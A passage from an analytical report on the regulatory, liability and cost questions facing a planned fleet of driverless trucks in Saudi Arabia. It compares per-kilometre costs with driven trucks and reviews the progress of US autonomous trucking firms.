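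The second problem is software updates. Any non-cosmetic change to a certified vehicle voids its certificate, and the company has to apply again. Yet SASO also requires the driving system to support updates, with a software identification number and procedures that follow UN Regulation 156. SASO's list of accepted standards for autonomous vehicles includes that regulation, along with standards on cybersecurity and functional safety.

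The sensible interpretation of the regulation is that a company needs new approval only for updates that affect what SASO certified. But retraining an end-to-end driving model can change how the truck behaves almost anywhere. If each retraining required a new application, Applied Intuition could not release improvements every few weeks. Only SASO can interpret the regulation, so before building a large fleet, the companies need to know from SASO whether retraining requires new approval.

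### The road

Volume 801 of the Saudi Highway Code deals with the road and its equipment. The Roads General Authority published a draft for consultation in November 2023, according to Alghamdi's *Driving into Saudi Arabia’s autonomous vehicle future*. The final version took effect in April 2026, according to Kurrant's *Saudi Arabia Amends Traffic Law to Assign Legal Liability*. Abbas describes it as covering physical and digital infrastructure, road operations, cybersecurity and pilot projects.

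Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia updates road code to support autonomous vehicles and smart mobility* (2025) reports that the code calls for pavement that can withstand vehicles repeatedly following the same path. This matters more for trucks than for taxis because a loaded truck does far more damage than a car. Human drivers vary their position slightly within a lane, which spreads the wear, but software that holds every truck to the same line would concentrate it in two narrow strips. Engineers could reduce the problem cheaply by having each truck drive slightly off-centre by a different amount, though a heavy truck has only about half a metre to spare on each side.

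According to Zawya, the code also requires communication devices that send data to vehicles. SASO's regulation requires manufacturers to declare any outside infrastructure their systems need for safe driving, so the maker of the Saudi trucks would have to state whether the trucks depend on such devices.

### The TGA's sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a regulator lets chosen companies test on public roads. Abbas says the TGA's sandbox is open to robotaxis, shuttles and delivery robots, and doesn't mention long-distance trucks. Several other bodies take part in the vetting, including the Saudi Data and AI Authority and the communications regulator.

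During a pilot, the vehicles must stay within a geofence, a digital boundary around approved zones and routes, and the TGA monitors them live. The operator needs a Saudi commercial licence or a licensed local partner, though the TGA may make exceptions for foreign companies. Humain could be that partner for Applied Intuition. A trucking service must also register separately with the TGA.

Live monitoring is harder on a desert highway than in a city. The truck has to connect through a Saudi telecoms company, and gaps in coverage could prevent the TGA from monitoring it for many kilometres. SDS might keep driving safely without a connection, as Applied Intuition claims for its mining vehicles, but the TGA would still have to decide how long a truck can be out of contact before it must stop.

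The communications regulator has relaxed its requirement to keep data inside the kingdom, but Abbas advises that local hosting remains important in projects with government-backed partners. Humain is government-backed, which is a reason to keep the trip data in its data centres instead of on Applied Intuition's infrastructure.

In December 2025 all permissions were still limited to the sandbox, according to Abbas. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles in Saudi Arabia* (March 2026) and Addleshaw Goddard's *Saudi Arabia’s latest AV amendments* (June 2026) also describe operations under TGA supervision, and neither mentions a permit for freight. The SASO regulation lets a manufacturer sell a certified driverless truck but doesn't give anyone the right to run a commercial fleet of them, and there is no sign yet of a standard TGA licence that would.

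### What the Riyadh robotaxis went through

The closest precedent is the robotaxi pilot in Riyadh, the only project known to have completed the TGA's whole process. The Chinese developer WeRide went through the sandbox, received the first autonomous driving permit and ran the cars with Uber and a local partner, AiDriver. The pilot began on 23 July 2025 in seven areas, including two airport terminals, a university and a railway station, and used highways and city streets, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia launches first pilot phase of self-driving vehicles in Riyadh* (2025).

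The pilot was supposed to last twelve months, but in late October the TGA reported that it had been a success, with more than 1,000 users. That is about eleven users a day. Gibson Dunn and Addleshaw Goddard repeat the number of users but give no figures for distance driven, takeovers or crashes. The partners hoped for full commercial service by the end of 2025, but Addleshaw Goddard was still calling the operations a pilot the following June.

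The pilot is a limited precedent for driverless trucks because every car had a safety officer on board. SASO's board had approved its regulation only six days before the launch, and the rules were not yet in force. Gibson Dunn reports that operators still had to show compliance with them, but that is different from obtaining the certificate a truck manufacturer now needs.

A truck programme would also need the TGA to approve a geofence hundreds of kilometres long, with places to stop and crews to recover vehicles. It would need evidence for both full and empty trailers, and then permission to remove the safety driver. The first step, a small supervised pilot on Saudi roads, is realistic by September 2027 because the TGA has shown that it can authorise one.

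### The June 2026 amendments

The General Directorate of Traffic can't fine a driver who doesn't exist. Amendments to the executive regulations of the Traffic Law, effective from 12 June 2026, deal with this by putting the owner in the driver's place. They make three main changes:

- Rules on driver authorisation no longer apply to vehicles that run without human intervention.
- The owner of such a vehicle must meet the driver's duties, such as obeying signs and giving way to emergency vehicles, and is liable for accidents as if driving.
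- The owner needs official approval before removing an autonomous vehicle from the register.

Under the first change, the owner of a driverless truck doesn't have to name an authorised driver. The change can sound broader in English, but the Arabic term in the proposal published by Okaz is *tafwid*. This is the permission an owner gives someone else to drive a vehicle, not a driving licence.

The third change lets the authorities keep track of each vehicle. A company would need approval before scrapping a damaged truck, which gives officials a chance to ask about unfinished investigations or missing data. The change could also slow a lender that wanted to repossess trucks and sell them abroad.

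A driver who is still supervising the vehicle must obey the traffic rules and remains responsible, according to Gulf News' *New rules clarify who is accountable when autonomous vehicles break traffic laws*. A safety driver could therefore be fined for a mistake the software made, unless the employer agreed to pay. Liability after a crash is less certain, because Addleshaw Goddard's summary describes the owner of "an autonomous vehicle" as liable without limiting this to unsupervised vehicles.

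The amendments also help Saudi Arabia comply with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under a 2020 amendment to the convention, an automated driving system can meet this requirement if it complies with national technical regulations and national law on its operation. Saudi Arabia now has both kinds of rules. But the exception applies only within the country that made the rules, according to the treaty text quoted by Alghamdi. A driverless truck from Jeddah would need separate permission to continue into the Emirates or Kuwait.

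### One crash, three owners

Suppose a driverless truck hits a broken-down car at night east of Taif, and the claims come to 2 million riyals ($533,000). Investigators put 70% of the blame on the software, which detected the car late, and 30% on a dirty lidar window that the owner's staff should have cleaned. The law gives the same first answer whoever owns the truck:

| Registered owner | Liable first | Where the owner could seek repayment | Main difficulty |
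|---|---|---|---|
| A haulier | The haulier | Applied Intuition, directly or through Humain | A small firm may have to pay long before it recovers anything |
| Humain | Humain | Applied Intuition | It would be making a claim against its main partner |
| A separate fleet company | The fleet company | Humain, Applied Intuition or both | It may own little except trucks bought with borrowed money |

Who finally pays then depends on the contracts. If Applied Intuition had agreed to cover all losses from software faults, it would repay 1.4 million riyals and the owner would bear 600,000. If the contract capped repayment at 1 million riyals per crash, the owner would bear the other million. Without such a clause, the owner would have to rely on general law, including the Civil Transactions Law's rules on harmful acts, and prove that the software was at fault. Applied Intuition might hold the evidence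 needed to prove this.

Addleshaw Goddard expects owners to negotiate clauses of this kind, because the amendments don't distinguish between a vehicle's owner and the developer of its driving system. Humain is much better placed to negotiate than a haulier with 30 trucks. Small hauliers would probably have to accept a standard contract, so its cap could matter more to them than the liability rule.

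If a leased truck is registered to a bank or leasing company, that owner could be liable for the truck's driving despite never having operated it. The owner would then want the haulier to cover its losses, and the haulier would seek to recover its own losses from the software supplier.

### How Dubai divides responsibility

Dubai's Law No. 9 of 2023 also gives injured people one company to claim against first: the operator, which must own the vehicles and is civilly liable for the harm they cause. But the law also regulates the agent, which distributes the vehicles. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the agent needs a permit from Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority and is responsible for the driving system.

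After the Taif crash, the injured people would be in much the same position under Saudi or Dubai law, but the regulator's powers would differ. Dubai's authority could act directly against the permit of the company responsible for the software. Saudi Arabia's closest equivalent is SASO's power over manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors. Applied Intuition would be none of these if it only supplied software to a truck maker, though SASO could still order the manufacturer or importer to recall the trucks.

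Dubai also requires approval before one operator transfers a vehicle to another, while the Saudi rule applies to deregistration. In 2025 Dubai added detailed operator obligations that depend on evidence and continuous monitoring, according to PwC's *Legal bulletin* (2026). Saudi Arabia may need similar obligations once its trucks leave the sandbox and the TGA has more than a handful of vehicles to supervise.

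### What the law leaves open

When Alghamdi wrote in April 2024 that Saudi Arabia had no specific law on autonomous vehicles, an owner could only guess who would be liable. The June amendments have since established who is liable first, but several questions remain.

One question is what "as if driving" means for fault. A human driver who behaves reasonably may not be to blame for a crash. A court could compare the truck with a careful human or with the best driving system available. If the truck hits an unlit car at night that a person would not have seen but a good lidar would have detected, the two standards give opposite results.

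Gulf News lists fines, impoundment and other penalties. Fines work on companies, but impounding one truck does little good if 2,000 others have the same software fault. Impounding them all would stop the freight service. Penalties designed for people, such as losing a licence, have no obvious equivalent for a corporate owner.

The rules also don't establish an independent body to investigate crashes. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the approval authority without delay, and SASO's regulation states that the purpose is to improve safety, not to assign blame. That encourages honest reporting, but somebody else has to work out who was at fault. Traffic police will need specialists to explain failures such as a neural network detecting a car too late.

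Insurers face the same problem. The amendments, as Addleshaw Goddard describes them, contain no special insurance scheme. An insurer normally judges risk partly by a driver's age and record. For a driverless truck, it would need the software's record, which barely exists, and it would have to allow for the chance that one faulty update causes many crashes in the same week.

SASO requires the truck to record events such as faults, emergency manoeuvres and messages to and from remote staff, each with a time, a position and the software version. The recordings must survive a crash, and investigators must be able to read them through a standard port. But SASO doesn't require the truck to record camera images or lidar scans, which would show what its sensors detected. It also leaves access to the recorded events to national legislation, so an owner who wants to prove a software fault should secure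 a right to the sensor recordings in the contract, before the first trip.

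## What the trucks would cost and who would pay

A driverless truck would probably cost more to run between Jeddah and Riyadh than a truck with a driver, even if the driving software were free. In the United States, the driver's pay is the main cost that automation removes, but Saudi hauliers pay their drivers far less. Humain and Applied Intuition have published no prices, so any estimate has to combine figures from elsewhere with assumptions.

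### What a driver costs

Naukrigulf, a recruitment site for the Gulf, puts the average pay of a heavy trailer driver in Saudi Arabia at 3,679 riyals ($981) a month, based on 24 reported salaries. Its page for trailer truck drivers gives a similar figure of 3,432 riyals, based on 17. Both samples are small. Paylab's *Lorry Driver* gives a wide range, from 2,417 to 10,450 riyals. Some recruits from abroad earn far less. Pakistan's Bureau of Emigration and Overseas Employment listed a job for a heavy truck driver in Riyadh at 1,200 riyals a month, in an offer that expired in January 2026.

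An employer also pays for residence permits, government levies on foreign workers, medical insurance, housing, flights home and a lump sum when the driver leaves. If these add about 2,300 riyals a month to Naukrigulf's average, a driver costs 6,000 riyals a month, or $19,200 a year.

If an ordinary truck runs nine hours a day, the middle of Al Majalla's range, it covers 216,000 km in 300 working days at 80 km/h. The driver then costs 8.9 cents per kilometre.

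Aurora, the American developer, wants to charge much more than this for its software. Its finance chief, David Maday, cited industry research that puts the average cost of trucking in the United States at $2.26 a mile, including about $1 for the driver's pay and benefits (MarketBeat, 2026). Aurora plans to charge about 85 cents a mile to do the driver's job, so an American haulier would save around 15 cents a mile on the driver alone.

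Aurora's price is 53 cents per kilometre, about six times what the Saudi driver costs. A haulier would break even at that price only if it were paying about 35,600 riyals a month for each driver. Even a driver at the top of Paylab's range, with the same extra costs, would cost 19 cents per kilometre.

### The cost of one kilometre

The driver is only one part of the cost, and a driverless truck might save money elsewhere by working longer hours. The cost per kilometre of either kind of truck is roughly

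c = P/L + rP/(2D) + S/D + k

where P is the price of the truck and its equipment, L is the distance it lasts, r is the interest rate, D is the distance it drives in a year, S is the yearly cost of staff, and k covers everything that rises with distance, such as diesel. The interest term has a 2 in it because the owner pays off the loan gradually and owes about half the price on average.

Al Majalla puts the price of a new heavy tractor unit at $150,000 to $220,000 and that of the sensors, computers and backup systems at $100,000 to $150,000, without naming a source for either range. It concludes that an equipped truck could cost up to $350,000, although its highest figures add up to $370,000. The midpoints are $185,000 for the tractor and $125,000 for the equipment, or $310,000 together.

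Aurora designed its second-generation hardware to last a million miles (1.6 million km), according to its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). A well-maintained tractor might last about as long.

Diesel is cheap in Saudi Arabia, but its price has nearly tripled since 2022. The state oil company Aramco reviews the price every January and raised it to 1.79 riyals ($0.48) a litre in 2026; in 2022 it was 0.63 riyals (Saudi Gazette, *Saudi Aramco raises diesel prices to SR1.79 per liter*, 2026). The world average was $1.19 a litre in February 2026 (GlobalPetrolPrices, *Saudi Arabia Diesel prices, 09-Feb-2026*, 2026). At the Saudi price, a truck that burns 35 litres per 100 km would use about $159 of diesel between Jeddah and Riyadh.

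Remote staff would probably earn more than drivers, especially if the jobs go to Saudis, as supporters of the plan hope. Saudis in the private sector earned 9,600 riyals a month on average in 2023, according to the Human Resources Development Fund's *The average wage of Saudis in the private sector rises* (2023). Employer's costs might bring that to 12,000 riyals a month, or $38,400 a year. A control centre needs about five employees to staff one seat day and night. If the person in each seat looks after ten trucks, remote assistance would cost $19,200 per truck per year, the same as one driver.

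| Item | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor | $185,000 | Middle of Al Majalla's range |
| Driving hardware | $125,000 | Middle of Al Majalla's range |
| Working life | 1.6 million km | Hardware from Aurora, tractor assumed |
| Interest | 8% a year | Assumed |
| Diesel | 35 litres per 100 km at 1.79 riyals | Official price, assumed consumption |
| Maintenance and tyres | 8 cents per km, or 9 with sensors to look after | Assumed |
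| Insurance | 3 cents per km | Assumed |
| Remote staff | $19,200 per truck per year | Average Saudi pay, assumed ten trucks per seat |
| Local legs | $40 more per trip than driving door to door | Assumed |
| Distance per year | 216,000 km with one driver, 432,000 km with two, 480,000 km driverless | 9, 18 and 20 hours a day |

The local legs add a cost because they require two yards, two handovers and extra trucks. With these assumptions, the costs in cents per kilometre are:

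| | One driver | Two drivers | Driverless, free software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Driving hardware | – | – | 7.8 |
| Interest | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Diesel | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Maintenance and tyres | 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Insurance | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Drivers or remote staff | 8.9 | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| Extra cost of local legs | – | – | 4.2 |
| **Total** | **51.6** | **49.9** | **58.9** |

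The driverless truck costs 7.3 cents more per kilometre than the truck with one driver. Removing the driver saves 8.9 cents, but the hardware, remote staff and local legs together add 16 cents. At Aurora's price for the software, the total would rise to about $1.12 per kilometre, more than twice the cost of an ordinary truck.

Market prices suggest that the figure of 51.6 cents per kilometre for ordinary trucks is about right. Nair (2025) reported in *UAE-Saudi Arabia shipping costs surge after strict rules on trucks' age* that hauliers charged 4,000 to 6,000 dirhams ($1,090 to $1,630) for a container truck between the Emirates and Saudi Arabia before rates jumped in 2025. At that figure, driving the roughly 1,000 km from Dubai to Riyadh and returning empty would cost about $1,030, just below the lowest rate hauliers charged.

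Many Saudi hauliers probably have lower costs than this because they buy used trucks. A $50,000 tractor with 800,000 km left in it would save almost 8 cents per kilometre on the vehicle and interest, though extra repairs would offset part of that. An autonomous truck needs backup brakes and steering, so its owner can't save money in the same way.

### Which assumption matters most

The price of the software affects the cost difference far more than any other assumption. The next table shows the difference in cost between the driverless truck and the truck with one driver when one assumption is changed at a time. A negative number means the driverless truck is cheaper.

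| Change | Difference, cents per km |
|---|---|
| None | +7.3 |
| The owner pays Aurora's price for software | +60.1 |
| The driverless truck works 12 hours a day instead of 20 | +11.7 |
| Each remote seat covers 30 trucks | +4.6 |
| Hardware costs half as much | +2.9 |
| A driver costs 12,000 riyals a month | −1.6 |
| Every truck lasts eight years, however far it drives | −3.2 |
| Drivers earn American pay | −9.0 |

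The last row uses $54,320 a year, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, which excludes benefits. That is 4.6 times the Saudi average on Naukrigulf, and the pay gap is the main reason a business that makes sense in Texas may not make sense near Taif.

A driverless truck with free software would break even only if a driver in Saudi Arabia cost about 80% more than the 6,000 riyals assumed here. That could happen if the government required hauliers to employ Saudi drivers, since a Saudi on average pay costs an employer about 12,000 riyals in total. But the plan includes no such rule, and even at 12,000 riyals the driverless truck would save only 1.6 cents, which leaves very little to pay for software.

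The row on truck life is less obvious. Longer hours double the work a truck does in a day, as Al Majalla points out, but tractors wear out mainly with distance. A truck that drives 480,000 km a year reaches 1.6 million km in three years and four months, while one with a single driver takes more than seven years. The owner gets the same distance from each tractor either way, so the longer hours save only interest. To last the assumed eight years, the driverless truck would have to cover 3.8 million km.

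Higher diesel prices would not change the comparison much, because both trucks burn about the same amount. At the world average price, each would cost about 25 cents more per kilometre.

### Other ways the trucks could pay for themselves

Because drivers' wages are low, replacing drivers saves little, so the companies emphasise the savings from running trucks for longer hours. But a haulier can also run a truck for longer by hiring a second driver, who can either ride along or take over at a rest area halfway. In the estimate above, a truck that runs 18 hours a day with two drivers costs the least.

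Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) promotes a route of more than 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix because one driver can't legally cover it without a long rest. This is a strong selling point where a second driver costs $54,000 a year or more, but a second Saudi driver costs about a third of that, including benefits.

A driverless truck takes 12 hours from Jeddah to Riyadh, while a truck with one driver, who has to sleep on the way, takes about 23. For a container of goods worth $50,000, financed at 8% a year, arriving 11 hours earlier saves about $5 in interest, or half a cent per kilometre. The benefit is greater for fresh food or an urgently needed machine part. Such cargo could justify a small premium service, but probably not thousands of trucks.

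Fewer crashes would save the owner little, because insurance is only about 3 cents of the total cost per kilometre. Halving premiums would save 1.5 cents, though premiums may well rise at first. Most of the benefit of safer trucks would go to other road users and public hospitals, which is a reason for the government to subsidise the trucks.

A driver shortage could strengthen the case for driverless trucks. Nair quotes a freight executive who said in 2025 that there weren't enough drivers, and freight has grown rapidly since. If trucks stand idle for lack of drivers, a driverless truck earns the full freight rate instead of just saving a wage. Rates can also rise sharply, as they did when Saudi Arabia enforced its age limit for trucks and the price of a container trip from the Emirates reached 8,000 to 9,000 dirhams.

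However, there is little sign of a lasting shortage in drivers' pay. Naukrigulf's average for heavy trailer drivers varies little across the Gulf, from 3,288 riyals in Kuwait to 3,679 in Saudi Arabia, and employers can recruit abroad at much lower rates. Hauliers would probably raise wages well before paying six times as much for software.

A lower software price is the most realistic way left to make the plan work. Copying software to another truck costs almost nothing, and Applied Intuition can spread its development costs over cars, mining equipment and military vehicles. A favourable scenario assumes that hardware costs, premiums and the extra cost of the local legs all halve, each remote seat covers 30 trucks, and maintenance costs no more than on an ordinary truck. The driverless truck then costs 47.2 cents per kilometre before software. The software would have to cost less than 4.4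 cents per kilometre to beat a truck with one driver, and less than 2.7 cents to beat a truck with two.

So Applied Intuition could charge hauliers up to 4.4 cents per kilometre, or 7 cents a mile, before using a driver became cheaper. That is a twelfth of Aurora's target. Charging the maximum would bring in about $21,000 per truck per year, or $106 million from 5,000 trucks, but would leave the hauliers with no saving.

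Halving the price of the hardware is plausible. Aurora expects its second generation to cut hardware costs by more than 50%, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Aurora's second quarter. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reported that Aurora described a third generation a week after launching the second, and that its supplier Aumovio is due to start production in the second half of 2027. If Applied Intuition's hardware develops as quickly, early buyers could find trucks bought in 2027 hard to resell two years later.

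### Keeping a truck busy for 20 hours

The estimate of 58.9 cents depends on a truck driving 20 hours a day. A trip from Jeddah to Riyadh takes 11.9 hours at 80 km/h, so the truck can spend only 2.4 hours at each end. In that time staff have to park it, unhook one trailer, attach another, check the brakes and tyres, clean the sensors and refuel. This is feasible only if the next trailer is already there.

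| Time at each end | Driving per day, Jeddah–Riyadh | Driving per day, Dammam–Riyadh |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 hours | 20 hours | 16 hours |
| 6 hours | 16 hours | 11 hours |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 7 hours |

Waiting affects the shorter route more because the truck turns around more often. With a six-hour wait at each end, a driverless truck between Dammam and Riyadh would operate for barely longer than one with a driver.

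Aurora's experience suggests that 20 hours of driving a day is too optimistic. Its trucks for the American haulier Werner averaged more than 4,000 miles a week, which management presented as high use, according to MarketBeat's *Aurora Innovation Q1 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). That is about 920 km a day, which takes 11.5 hours at 80 km/h and less at American highway speeds. Aurora assumes more than 200,000 miles (322,000 km) per truck per year in its long-term plans, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Evercore ISI's Autonomous, ADAS & AI Forum summary*. That is two-thirds of the distance assumed for the Saudi truck. At 322,000 km a year, the Saudi truck would cost about 62 cents per kilometre before software.

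A local driver collects the container from the port, so queues there need not delay the driverless truck. The hours when Saudi cities keep heavy trucks off busy roads need not delay it either, provided the yards are outside the restricted area. Local trucks and trailers wait instead, and they are much cheaper than an autonomous tractor.

A fleet of 1,000 driverless trucks working 20 hours a day would bring about 840 trailers a day to each city's yards and take as many away. If a city closed its roads to trucks for eight hours a day, about 280 trailers would build up in its yards waiting to enter the city, and the operator would need another 280 ready to leave. If both cities did this, the total would be about 1,100 trailers. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost $34 million, around a tenth of the price of the trucks. The local fleet would also need 50% more vehicles, because it would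 have to move a day's cargo in 16 hours.

If the operator saved money on trailers or yard space, the expensive trucks would stand idle. According to Quartr, Aurora's customers prefer flexibility about where trucks go, and most of their destinations are within five miles of a highway. A Saudi warehouse that close to a highway could do without a local leg once the system could handle the last few kilometres.

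### Three ways to organise the business

Of the three arrangements Al Majalla suggests, buying the trucks and renting the driving system would require the most from Saudi hauliers. This model is called driver-as-a-service, and Aurora intends to start moving customers to it in 2027. According to 中财网, the haulier Hirschbach has signed a memorandum of understanding to add 500 of Aurora's trucks to its fleet in 2027 and 2028. Driver-as-a-service suits developers because they earn a fee on every mile without buying vehicles.

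Hirschbach alone has committed to more trucks than nearly any Saudi haulier is likely to own. A Saudi firm with fewer than 30 trucks would have to pay about twelve times the average price of an imported truck for each autonomous one, and it would be the first to pay after a crash. Banks would hesitate to lend against the trucks, because a truck fitted for one company's software may be worth little if that company leaves the country. At Aurora's prices, a trip from Jeddah to Riyadh would cost the haulier about $1,060, including the truck, compared with $490 for a truck with a driver.

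The technology firm can instead run the trucks and sell transport, as Aurora does now. Aurora holds the operating permits, controls and insures the vehicles, and aims to earn more than $2 a mile, according to 中财网. The 200 driverless trucks it plans to have by the end of 2026 would bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 per truck, which is equivalent to each truck driving 200,000 miles a year at $2 a mile.

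That price is 11% below the average American cost of $2.26 a mile, so customers have a reason to pay it. At the same rate, the trip to Riyadh would cost about $1,180. Customers don't have to take on any risk, which helps a new service win business, but the developer has to pay for everything until the trucks make money. Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million, and used $225 million in cash.

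Applied Intuition has so far sold software and neither made nor operated self-driving vehicles, 董 reported in *估值翻番至300亿美元，自动驾驶软件商Applied Intuition跻身AI独角兽顶级梯队*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. The article lists Humain among the company's customers, alongside Isuzu and Volkswagen. If that is accurate, Humain will pay Applied Intuition and will have to recover the money from hauliers or cargo owners.

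The most likely way to begin is therefore with a fleet owned by Humain or by a company it sets up. A single owner could order identical trucks, build the yards, decide which routes come first and absorb losses that a small haulier could not. Gulf investors have shown interest in businesses with vehicle fleets. Abu Dhabi's state investor Mubadala recently led a funding round that valued Moove, a mobility company, at $2.1 billion, according to Bloomberg News.

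To win customers, Humain would have to match ordinary hauliers' rates. If it charged $490 for a trip that cost it $559 before software, it would lose $69 per trip. Each truck would make about 505 trips a year, so 5,000 trucks would lose about $175 million a year.

Low wages make the supervised stage unusually affordable. A truck with self-driving hardware and one safety driver would cost about 63 cents per kilometre before software and remote staff, which is 11 cents more than an ordinary truck. For 5,000 trucks each driving 216,000 km a year, the extra cost would be about $120 million a year. A state-backed company like Humain could afford that, so it could meet its target with a person in every cab.

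### How much capital the fleet needs

Al Majalla puts the price at $350,000 per truck. Each truck lasts only three years and four months, so at that price, replacing worn-out trucks would cost an average of $105,000 a year for each truck in the fleet.

| Trucks | Purchase cost | Yearly replacement cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $350 million | $105 million |
| 2,000 | $700 million | $210 million |
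| 5,000 | $1.75 billion | $525 million |
| 9,000 | $3.15 billion | $945 million |

A truck that entered full service at the start of 2027 would need replacing around April 2030, before the latest date the deadline could mean. Trailers, yards, control centres, recovery crews and mapping would cost extra, as would import and adaptation, which Al Majalla's figure excludes.

The purchase cost overstates what the country as a whole would have to spend. One driverless truck working 20 hours a day does the work of 2.2 trucks with one driver each. Hauliers who would otherwise have bought those trucks new, at $185,000 each, would avoid spending about $411,000. Automation therefore takes less money at the start, but the owner has to replace the truck sooner. The saving disappears if the automated truck works only as many hours a day as an ordinary one, as it would with one safety driver.

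### Humain's money

Humain is backed by the PIF, which controls about $900 billion, and, according to Bloomberg News, by Aramco. *HumAIn* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of national AI policies, states that the PIF has allocated more than $40 billion to AI ventures including Humain. Five thousand trucks would cost about 4% of that.

Most of the money is meant for data centres, though. Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Fortune. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimates that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, even if companies build only about half of the data centres they have announced.

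The PIF also wants its companies to rely on it less. Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal told Fortune that the fund had been explicit about this, and called Humain's preparations for a stock market listing a "funding-discipline decision". Amin, Humain's chief executive, aims to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Humain is also seeking local and foreign investors for a $2.5 billion fund to build more data centres. Five thousand trucks would cost 70% of that amount, but investors in the data-centre fund have not agreed to finance trucks.

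Fortune also reports that executives at G42, the Emirati AI firm, have held preliminary discussions with American companies about selling a majority stake. Humain is seeking outside capital too, but Fortune doesn't report that it is negotiating such a sale.

A listing by 2029 would come when the truck fleet had to grow fastest. Davis warned that Humain would face public investors with most of its construction spending still ahead. A truck network could help sell the shares, because it would give Humain a visible use for its AI. It would also bring recurring losses and equipment that wears out quickly. Shareholders in New York would be less patient with these than a sovereign wealth fund that wants to develop Saudi logistics.

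Humain has one more possible source of money, a venture capital fund that it first outlined at $10 billion and now says could launch at a larger size by the end of 2026. According to Amin, the fund will invest only in companies that use Saudi data centres or establish a workforce in the kingdom. Applied Intuition's Riyadh office would help the company qualify. Neither company has announced such an investment, and it wouldn't necessarily pay for any trucks.

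### Applied Intuition's valuation

A funding round in 2025 valued Applied Intuition at $15 billion, with the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors, according to Bloomberg News. In October 2026 the company was considering offers at valuations of at least $30 billion, which would probably lead to a round of at least $1 billion within months, according to Palazzolo's *Applied Intuition Fields Offers at $30 Billion Valuation*. These were still offers, so $15 billion remains the last valuation at which investors are known to have bought shares.

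Applied Intuition had $400 million in annual recurring revenue at the end of 2024, and its revenue had been doubling every year, according to its investor Andreessen Horowitz. At a $30 billion valuation, investors would be paying 75 times the 2024 figure. They would be counting mainly on growth, and a contract for thousands of trucks supports that expectation long before it earns much.

Applied Intuition is unlikely to run out of money during the Saudi project. It had raised $1.2 billion before the October offers, and Andreessen Horowitz said in July 2026 that most of it was unspent. But 5,000 trucks would cost more than the company had ever raised, which is another reason to expect Humain or someone else to own them.

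Bloomberg names only one Gulf investor in Applied Intuition, Qatar's fund, and 董 lists only American venture capital firms. Unless Humain or the PIF holds an undisclosed stake, the Saudi side would pay most of the cost of the trucks and share in the rise in Applied Intuition's value only as far as the contract allows.

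## Growing from today's small fleets to thousands of trucks

Aurora plans to end 2026 with 200 driverless trucks. Humain and Applied Intuition would need at least ten times as many by 2030, and they have not yet announced a first freight trip.

### Who runs driverless trucks today

Aurora launched its commercial service between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Soon afterward, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put an observer in the cab, and Aurora's trucks have carried one for most of the time since. The observer doesn't drive, and Aurora counts the trips as driverless. In early 2026 Aurora told shareholders that a new fleet, based on a truck from another manufacturer, International, would run without an observer. Those trucks entered commercial service in late July, according to 中财网.

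Most of Aurora's early mileage is therefore not strictly driverless. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that the total had reached 440,000 miles (708,000 km) on ten routes by June 2026.

The mileage also points to a very small fleet. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) put the total at 100,000 miles in early October, and its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) put it at 250,000 in January. The trucks covered about 45,000 miles a month that autumn, but only about 38,000 a month from January to June. Two or three trucks could have done all of this driving if each averaged 4,000 miles a week, as Aurora's trucks for Werner did.

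Yet Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, had expected ten trucks to be operating by the end of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). Either some of the trucks were late or they spent a lot of time parked. Weather is one likely reason. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported that Aurora did not expect to finish validating its system for rain and high wind until January 2026, about nine months after the launch.

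Almost all the growth to 200 trucks therefore has to come in the last five months of 2026. In its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) still expected to put "hundreds of driverless trucks on the road this year". Its revenue forecast of $14 million to $16 million for 2026 suggests it expected most of them late in the year. At $400,000 per truck per year, 200 trucks would earn $6.7 million a month. After the $2 million earned in the second quarter, the rest of the forecast equals only about two months of income from all 200 trucks.

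Kodiak, another American developer, is close to launching driverless trucks on the highway. It has hauled freight between Dallas and Houston with safety drivers since 2019 and has covered more than 3.5 million miles (5.6 million km) on the 219-mile route, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). In August it began daily practice runs with the hardware and software it plans to use for driverless trips.

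Each month, Kodiak publishes the percentage of claims and evidence in its safety case that it considers materially complete. Kodiak AI (2026) put this at 84% in February and 93% at the end of August. It had reached 99% by the end of October, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), which adds that Kodiak will launch only when the safety case is complete. IKEA is to be the first customer. On 1 December, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described the company as nearing its driverless highway debut. Although little of the safety case remains, the last 1% could take longer than the previous ten percentage points.

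Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in autumn 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026), though the trucks may still have people in their cabs. Gatik, which automates smaller box trucks, began running them with no one on board between Walmart sites in Arkansas in 2021. That first route was only about 11 km long, a very different task from crossing a desert. In China, Pony.ai has designed convoys in which a truck with a person aboard leads four with no one aboard. These convoys could suit a Saudi highway, but they would still need one person for every five trucks.

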